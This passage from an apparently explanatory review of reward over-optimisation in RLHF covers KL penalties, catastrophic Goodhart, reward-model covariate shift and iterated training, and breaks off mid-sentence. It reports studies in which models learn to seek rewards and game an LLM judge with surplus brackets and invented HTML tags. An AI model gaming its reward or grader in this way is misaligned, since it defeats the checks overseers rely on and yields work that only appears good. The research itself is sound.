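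On 3 December 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a more general account that covers other traits, called trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that people can compare and check. Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition does this for only one trait and an idealised optimiser.

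Reward-seeking, which means caring about whatever the grader rewards rather than the task itself, matters particularly for the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for it by training a model on synthetic documents that describe the preferences of its grader and the preferences or rules of another authority, such as users or the law, and then observing which the model follows. Apollo Research reports that after the researchers deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards, its average shift in favour of the grader was 86%, against 33% for the unmodified model. It concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

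*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The replication was small and covered a single model family, so it limits how far the original finding generalises more than it contradicts it. The training stage it examined used verifiable rewards, so it does not show whether PPO against a learned reward model has the same effect.

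## What the KL penalty prevents and what it does not

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation mostly without a KL penalty. Most RLHF systems use one, and Lambert describes it as still the most popular way of restraining the policy in 2026. The policy that maximises the penalised objective determines how far the penalty can prevent the decline Gao and colleagues recorded, and a short derivation gives that policy exactly.

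### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ turns the penalised objective into

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the bracket equals the logarithm of $\pi(y)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. That denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

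$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. It is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Training on the penalised objective therefore means reducing the divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, which is a different quantity from the divergence in the penalty.

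When $\beta$ is very large, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is close to one for every response and the optimum is almost the reference policy. As $\beta$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the reference policy could have generated. The average gold reward can fall as $\beta$ decreases, but the average proxy reward cannot, because its rate of increase with $1/\beta$ equals the variance of the proxy reward under $\pi^*$.

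An invented example with three possible responses shows the difference. A plain answer has proxy and gold scores of 1, and a good answer has proxy and gold scores of 2. A bad answer that the reward model overrates has a proxy score of 4 and a gold score of −2.

| $\beta$ | Plain | Good | Overrated | KL (nats) | Average proxy | Average gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
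| 10 | 67.8% | 32.0% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.14 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 0.87 | 2.03 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 6.76 | 3.97 | −1.95 |

The gold reward rises and then collapses, even though every row solves the penalised problem exactly. The formula uses only a response's reference probability and proxy reward, so nothing in it separates a response that deserves its score from an overrated one. The penalty delays the shift to the overrated answer because that answer is rare under the reference policy, but a small enough $\beta$ overcomes any degree of rarity.

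At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$, the value used for InstructGPT. The second figure is less extreme than it looks, because a particular 200-token response may have a probability of only $e^{-200}$ under the reference model. Still, the optimum at $\beta = 0.02$ is probably much further from the reference model than a normal PPO run gets.

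### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

The same formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) take the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, one could sample from $\pi^*$ without any training by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with a probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive.

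On this reading, $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update. The mathematics is older than RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof for any $\beta$ and notes that the result was already known in the literature on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. In this picture, PPO performs variational inference, searching for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent.

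The reading is useful because it separates failures where the target distribution is wrong from failures where training doesn't get close to it. The last row of the table is a failure of the first kind, so a better optimiser would only reach the wrong distribution sooner.

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the KL term, rather than reward maximisation, explains why RLHF works. They argue that maximising reward alone produces degenerate text, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do well. Developers have since trained reasoning models without a KL penalty, which counts against this claim as a general rule.

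A posterior is also only as good as its likelihood, and a reward model's score is not a calibrated probability of anything people want. Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given and acknowledge that reward models can be exploited. They concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't yet explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

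### Why staying close should help

The first argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps text fluent. Without it, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however strange. Korbak and colleagues list tasks, from translation to code generation, in which researchers saw text become less fluent and less varied when they maximised reward. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and large numbers of special characters among the signs that a run has gone wrong.

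The KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often writes text that has a tiny probability under the reference model. It therefore works well against such text, but it is weak against flattery or confident error, which the reference model already writes fluently and fairly often.

The second argument concerns the reward model, which learned from responses much like the reference policy's and should be most accurate there. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this a precise form. Let $h(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on response $y$. Then for every positive number $\lambda$,

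$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[h(y)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{\lambda h(y)}\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The left side is the average error on the new policy's responses. On the right, the first term grows as the policy drifts, while the second stays fixed because it depends only on the reference policy. Suppose the errors under the reference policy have mean $\mu$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ then gives an upper bound of $\mu + s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the average error. At a KL of 8 nats, the average error can be at most $4s$ above $\mu$.

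This guarantee is loose, and nobody can compute it in practice because the true errors are unknown. It also disappears if very large errors are too common under the reference policy, because the second term is then infinite. Wang and colleagues use the KL divergence as a warning that the reward has become less reliable, rather than adding it to the objective as a penalty.

### The early-stopping result

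Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at several strengths in PPO runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward settle at an earlier point on that curve, so an unpenalised run stopped at the same KL distance would have reached the same gold reward.

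At a given KL distance, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised runs but the same gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. One likely reason is that the penalty favours the changes that raise the proxy most per nat of KL, and in this experiment the extra proxy reward did not improve quality. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold.

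Gao and colleagues reported some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without the KL penalty were also restrained, because in a well-tuned implementation PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the starting model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not say why.

A KL penalty that is equivalent to early stopping can still be useful, because early stopping prevents over-optimisation if it comes at the right moment. The experiment compared runs at equal KL distance, but a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps ends up at very different distances with and without the penalty.

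### Later comparisons with and without the penalty

For the same length of training, PPO can produce a much worse policy without the KL penalty than with it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, and had a larger language model compare its summaries with human ones. The supervised model that PPO started from won 25.6% of comparisons. PPO with the penalty raised this to 40.2%, at 9.2 nats from the reference. Without the penalty, the policy drifted to 192.6 nats and won only 7.2%.

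These are end points, so they don't show how good the unpenalised policy was when it passed 9 nats. It may have been just as good, as the early-stopping result would predict. Wang and colleagues support that possibility with a half-billion-parameter policy they trained using PPO and no explicit penalty. Averaged over five seeds, the gold reward rose to a peak 1.20 points above its starting value at about 27 nats, then declined.

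A second set of runs by Xu and colleagues shows that moving far from the initial policy isn't harmful in itself. They retrained the reward model to give low scores to responses it might overrate. PPO without a penalty then won 40.8% of comparisons at a distance of 114 nats, against 36.0% at 11.6 nats with the penalty. Because this reward model was harder to exploit, the policy could safely have moved further than the penalty allowed.

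*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two conditions under three kinds of reward, using a variant of GRPO, not PPO, on Qwen 2.5 models. The first three rows of the table give win rates against reference answers to general instructions. The rest give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

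| Source of the reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
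| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The rows for the learned reward model are the hardest to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues stopped these runs early based on the win rate during training, so the unpenalised policies did not do worse simply because they trained too long. The penalty still helped at every size. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since they searched for the best penalty strength and the unpenalised runs had no such setting to tune. The algorithm may matter too. They made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and PPO did not restrain the policy as it had in the earlier experiment. The early-stopping result therefore looks more like a finding about one well-tuned PPO set-up than a general law.

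The worst failure occurred when the judge supplied the reward. The judge saw the correct answer to each problem and scored the response from 1 to 5, yet in the smaller model's runs the policy learned to raise that score with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.9% comes from a single run at the larger size, and the difference at the smaller size is within the spread between seeds, so the table is better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how often it does. When a rule checked the answer instead, the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by about eight points and barely changed the larger model's.

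### Catastrophic Goodhart

Such experiments can't show whether a KL penalty would work for every reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove from four premises that it would not.

1. The proxy reward is the sum of true quality and an error: $U = V + X$.
2. The errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed among the reference policy's responses. This means that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly, as $t$ grows, than any exponential $e^{-kt}$ with $k > 0$.
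3. True quality is light-tailed, so extremely good responses are much rarer than extremely high scores.
4. The reward depends only on the finished text, and the model writes that text by appending tokens. Any reweighting of finished responses therefore corresponds to some policy.

Now take a policy that behaves like the reference except that, with a small probability $c/t$, it gives a response scoring above $t$. These rare responses add at least about $c$ points to the average proxy reward, since each is worth more than $t$. If $p(t)$ is the reference policy's own probability of such a score, the KL divergence is at most about

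$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases, however large the gain $c$ in proxy reward. By the third premise, a policy so close to the reference can't have much higher true quality, because raising the average of a light-tailed quantity takes a substantial KL divergence.

In each of the illustrative cases below, rare responses in the tail raise the policy's average proxy reward by between 10 and 15 points.

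| Chance of a score above $t$ under the reference | 1 response in 100 scores above 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 scores above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| normal distribution (light) | about 5,000 nats | about 5,000,000 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the sum $Z$ in the closed-form optimum is infinite for every choice of $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no optimum and can grow without bound.

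The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that PPO finds them. PPO learns from responses it has sampled, and it won't sample a response with a probability of $10^{-18}$ in any realistic run. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the course of training, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, perhaps with some real improvement. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe. Technically, every reward model with a finite context window is bounded, so in practice the worry is rewards that behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

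If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that average true quality instead grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. In the closed form, the weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so the optimum shifts towards better responses just as it would with a perfect reward model. Under these assumptions a weaker penalty is always better, and there is no over-optimisation for the penalty to prevent.

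Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet among responses with extremely high proxy scores, average quality approaches zero, because such a score is more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre response than from extraordinary quality.

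To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

They also used an automated attack to search for token sequences to which Starling would give unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable under Llama 2 that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the starting model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026 points, a very small gain for so large a divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and results from two 2023 models may not hold for all later ones, but the evidence suggests that heavy tails were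 not the usual cause of over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors in real reward models depend on quality, and the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the public models too. If dependence is the cause, the KL penalty can limit the damage but is not guaranteed to. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

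### What a nat of divergence measures

The penalty weights every nat of KL divergence equally, although some nats change a response far more than others. If training changes only a model's choice between near-synonyms, at an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 400-token answer is 20 nats, yet no reader would notice the change. If training instead raises the rate at which the model refuses a certain request from 1% to 99% and changes nothing else, the divergence is only 4.5 nats.

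Within one training method, the mixture of trivial and important changes stays similar, so KL divergence gives regular curves. Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling showed that different methods produce different mixtures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, unpenalised GRPO reached its best gold reward at 39 nats and PPO at 27, and GRPO's peak was higher. A limit of 30 nats would have stopped GRPO too early and let PPO run past its best point.

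### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

With a fixed $\beta$, the developer sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, and training determines how far the policy moves from the reference model. An adaptive $\beta$ instead lets the developer choose a target KL divergence. The software raises $\beta$ when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below. Kwa and colleagues trace this rule to Ziegler and colleagues, who applied RLHF to language models before InstructGPT. The original PPO paper has a similar rule, but it controls only the size of a single update.

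A target in nats doesn't depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, but it has the weaknesses of KL divergence as a measure, including its tendency to grow with the length of the response. It can also cause the over-optimisation it is meant to prevent. If the gold reward peaks at 10 nats and the target is 20, the rule keeps lowering $\beta$ until the policy has moved past the peak.

Kwa and colleagues also consider a toy model in which the divergence is held at a fixed value and the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the divergence reaches its limit, the policy can still raise its proxy reward by making the exploits more extreme, offsetting the added divergence by letting ordinary quality slip back towards the reference. They conjecture that true quality would end up near its starting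 level if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, but they did not test this in training.

### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that, among recent projects that train models to reason, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed the KL term, while the Kimi team kept it to keep training stable. The main reason for removing it is that it does little to protect the reward when a program checks the final answer against a known solution. Such a program works equally well on any response whose answer it can read, whereas a learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from. The penalty also slows training and restricts how far the model can depart from its old way of solving problems. Without it, the developer no longer needs to run the frozen reference model during training.

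Reinforcement learning may also depend less on the KL penalty than its designers expected. Lambert describes 2026 work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the original model, even without a penalty. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model further and caused more forgetting of earlier skills. However, this tendency does not limit how far a policy can move, since the summarisation policy trained without a penalty reached 192.6 nats.

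The argument for dropping the penalty applies only when the reward is a real check of the answer. Developers also use language models to judge proofs and other work that a simple program can't mark. The reward is then again a model's estimate, which a policy can learn to exploit even if the judge is given the solution.

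## How the policy and the reward model depend on each other

The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model can score reliably. Developers can also try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. In the classic set-up, the reward model stays frozen during PPO. In iterated RLHF, the developer periodically pauses PPO, collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, and trains a new reward model on them. Each reward model then shapes the policy that produces the next one's training data. This loop can correct the reward model's errors, but under some conditions it perpetuates them.

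### Covariate shift with a frozen reward model

PPO causes covariate shift, because it changes the mix of responses the reward model scores but not people's preference between any two given responses. This shift would do little harm if some setting of the reward model's parameters matched people's preferences exactly, because enough comparisons would reveal that setting, and it would be right for any response. But real reward models are misspecified, meaning that no setting is right for every response. Training the reward model therefore finds the best compromise, which depends on the responses in its data.

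Suppose that only an answer's length matters. An answer of $L$ hundred words has a true score of $-(L-3)^2$, so 300 words is ideal. The reward model can learn only a straight line, which changes the score by a fixed number of points for each extra hundred words.

1. The supervised model writes answers of 100 and 200 words, with true scores of −4 and −1. The reward model learns to add 3 points per hundred words.
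2. PPO follows this slope until the policy writes answers of 500 and 600 words.
3. The reward model now scores a 600-word answer 12 points above a 200-word one, although its true score is 8 points lower.
4. A million more comparisons of 100- and 200-word answers would only confirm the slope of 3. Comparisons of 500- and 600-word answers would give a slope of −5.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the argument in general form. (Ackermann also led the 2026 comparison of runs with and without a KL penalty.) Let $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ be the parameters that best fit unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses, and $\phi_\pi$ those that best fit comparisons of the current policy's. Write $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ for the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses. By definition,

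$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi_\pi)$$

and the two sides generally differ once the policy has moved. PPO computes its updates from an estimate of $\phi_{\text{ref}}$, so it heads for the policy that is best under the wrong approximation. Even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training steps, it need not reach the best policy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an upper limit on the harm. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of responses it learned from. If the prompts stay the same, then

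$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi - r^*]\bigr| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

The coefficient $C$ is 1 when the policy equals the reference, and it grows as the policy favours responses that were rare in the training data. If one type of response makes up 1% of that data but 50% of the current policy's output, $C$ is about 5. A reward model that is wrong by one point on this type and right on everything else has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1 on the training data, so the error would hardly show in a test on that data. Its average error on the policy's responses is 0.5, almost exactly the formula's upper limit, because half of those responses are of this type.

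The bound is far too loose to give a useful numerical estimate for real runs. $C$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so at 10 nats it is at least 148, and the bound exceeds the whole reward scale unless the training error is below 0.007. The bound is more useful for deciding which data to collect. More comparisons of the old kind reduce only $L_{\text{train}}$, while comparisons closer to the current policy's responses reduce $C$. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's measured and true performance, and the reward error is only one part of that gap. The other parts come from testing on a finite sample and from clipping extreme log ratios in the KL penalty. Testing on more prompts reduces only the sampling part.

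### Reweighting the old comparisons

New comparisons cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), multiplies each comparison's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\;\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

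If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. The probability that a person prefers one response to the other cancels because it is the same under both policies. In the example about length, a few comparisons of long answers in the original data would gain weight as the policy's answers grew longer, and the slope would eventually turn negative.

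An exact correction would require retraining the reward model after every policy update, which would take too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 training samples. At each retraining they also reset the critic and move the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. Retraining more often gave worse results, probably because PPO used a poorly trained critic after each reset.

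The experiments tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat answers. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons and later judged the results. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset.

| Model and task | Before RL | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
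| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (GRPO, not PPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points after reinforcement learning. The other rows are single runs. On summaries, the three-stage version trained for as long as PPO, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and the final verdicts, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0% for PPO.

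It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate single-seed test on Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came with the new reference, and the rest is not much larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

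The reweighting may have added little because the weights used were nearly equal. A response's probability ratio is a product over all its tokens, so exact weights vary enormously and a few comparisons would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues prevented this by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of $e^{40}$ into 1.04. Their proof that the correction finds the best available reward model applies to exact weights, and its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

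The evidence for the correction itself is better in their toy problem, where the policy chooses a point on a plane and the weights need no flattening. Ordinary PPO stagnated, while three stages of reweighting brought the policy close to the best point. Covariate shift convincingly explains over-optimisation in that setting, but importance weighting alone has not yet been shown to repair the shift for whole responses from a language model.

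### Matching new responses to labelled ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, by Wu and Choudhury (2025), presents DIAL, a method for training a reward model without probability ratios. DIAL uses labelled comparisons of one kind of text and unlabelled examples of another, which can be the current policy's responses. It trains the reward model to represent both kinds similarly internally, in the hope that what it learned from the labelled kind will carry over to the other.

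The network has two outputs. One is the usual reward, which learns from the labelled comparisons. The other is a discriminator, which learns to give the two kinds of text scores that are as far apart as possible. The difference between its average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around. The rest of the network then changes to reduce this distance, the discriminator learns again, and so on. If the reward can't change faster than a rate $K$ as its input changes, Wu and Choudhury derive the bound

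$$\text{error on new text} \;\le\; \text{error on labelled text} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. Unlike a probability ratio, this distance stays meaningful even when the two kinds of text do not overlap at all.

Most of the tests of DIAL concern transfer between datasets rather than between policies. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labelled posts were in English and the test data was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% in transfer from formally worded posts to ordinary internet writing, and from 84.5% to 92.0% when only ten examples of a safety dataset had labels. In transfer from short fragments of student essays to whole essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human marks from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler method reached 0.562.

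A small synthetic task shows an error that DIAL can reduce. The reward model had to recognise the odd one out in a list of five foods. If all its labelled lists contained four fruits and one other item, it could learn to reward "not a fruit" without comparing the items. A reward model with ordinary training was right 31.8% of the time on the new category, averaged over 20 pairs of food categories, which is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. DIAL raised the average to 55.9%.

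Wu and Choudhury ran one test of the shift that PPO causes, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the model correctly complied or refused, as judged by a larger language model. After each pass of PPO through the data, they sampled one response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to those responses. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They report this result only as curves. They also lowered the learning rate during the DIAL runs but not the ordinary ones, although they found that the same schedule did not help ordinary PPO. The task is small and has only two correct behaviours, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended answers.

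Making two sets of text look alike doesn't guarantee that the good responses in one will match the good responses in the other. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network could match them wrongly and still do well on the labelled text. Like reweighting, DIAL adds no new information about what people want. If the original comparisons left out a kind of response, only new feedback can show what people think of it.

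### What repeated rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their PPO scaling law to estimate the benefit of collecting new feedback. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. A single round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\bigl(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\bigr)$ in gold reward, and all $k$ rounds together gain

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

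This is $b\,d\log k$ more than a single round gives over the same distance. With the illustrative values $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the predictions are as follows.

| Rounds | Distance per round | KL per round (nats) | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 9.33 |

With four rounds, the gain more than doubles because the policy is trained against each reward model only over the steep early part of that model's curve. A developer would replace each reward model long before its errors start to matter.

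The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as good a guide from its starting point as the first was. This could fail if people find better responses harder to tell apart. The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds. This second assumption is based on the unpenalised runs of Gao and colleagues, in which the KL divergence grew quadratically and $d$ therefore grew in proportion to the number of steps.

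Even if both assumptions hold, the formula can't be right for very many rounds, because short rounds use only the start of the PPO law, where the law is unreliable, and the predicted reward rises without limit as rounds get shorter. Retraining also leaves $a$ unchanged, so it does not recover the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to noise in the reward model. They did not test the formula and left experiments with several rounds to later work.

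### What repeated rounds gained in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how the policy and reward model affect each other over four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, used in place of human labellers, labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the labels, then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all the results cover eight seeds, which is unusually many for this kind of work.

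Retraining helped substantially. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances, as long as PPO restarted from the supervised model each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with every round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round the two distributions diverged again when the policy moved far enough.

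The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Part of this advantage comes from the amount of data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly outperformed the first-round model, so where the data comes from matters too. The first reward model had so little data that there was a lot of room for improvement, and retraining might help less in a system that starts with tens of thousands of comparisons.

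The policy's starting point mattered just as much, and restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When PPO continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimisation in the second round kept the average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting, with training data chosen the same way, gave an improvement in every round. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the most badly over-optimised runs did not recover.

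These results match the formula's predictions that retraining helps and that each extra round gains less, but they don't confirm its mechanism. The formula treats the rounds as short stages of a single run, so each round has to start where the last one ended, which was the worst starting point in this experiment. However, every round in the experiment ran well into over-optimisation, whereas the four-round example in the table stops each round at 6.25 nats. The most successful runs restarted from the supervised model and gained from a better reward model, which corresponds to a change in $a$ or $b$ that the formula rules out. Nobody has yet shown that short rounds from the latest policy would produce the predicted gains.

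### When retraining reinforces the errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that iterated RLHF has a flaw that more rounds do not fix. They describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its responses determine the data, and the reward model is the follower because it is trained on those data.

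A change in the policy has two effects on the reward it will earn. It changes which responses the current reward model scores, and it changes the data that determine the next reward model. PPO calculates only the first effect, since it treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive the second, which they call parameter steering, and show that a policy that accounted for both would maximise

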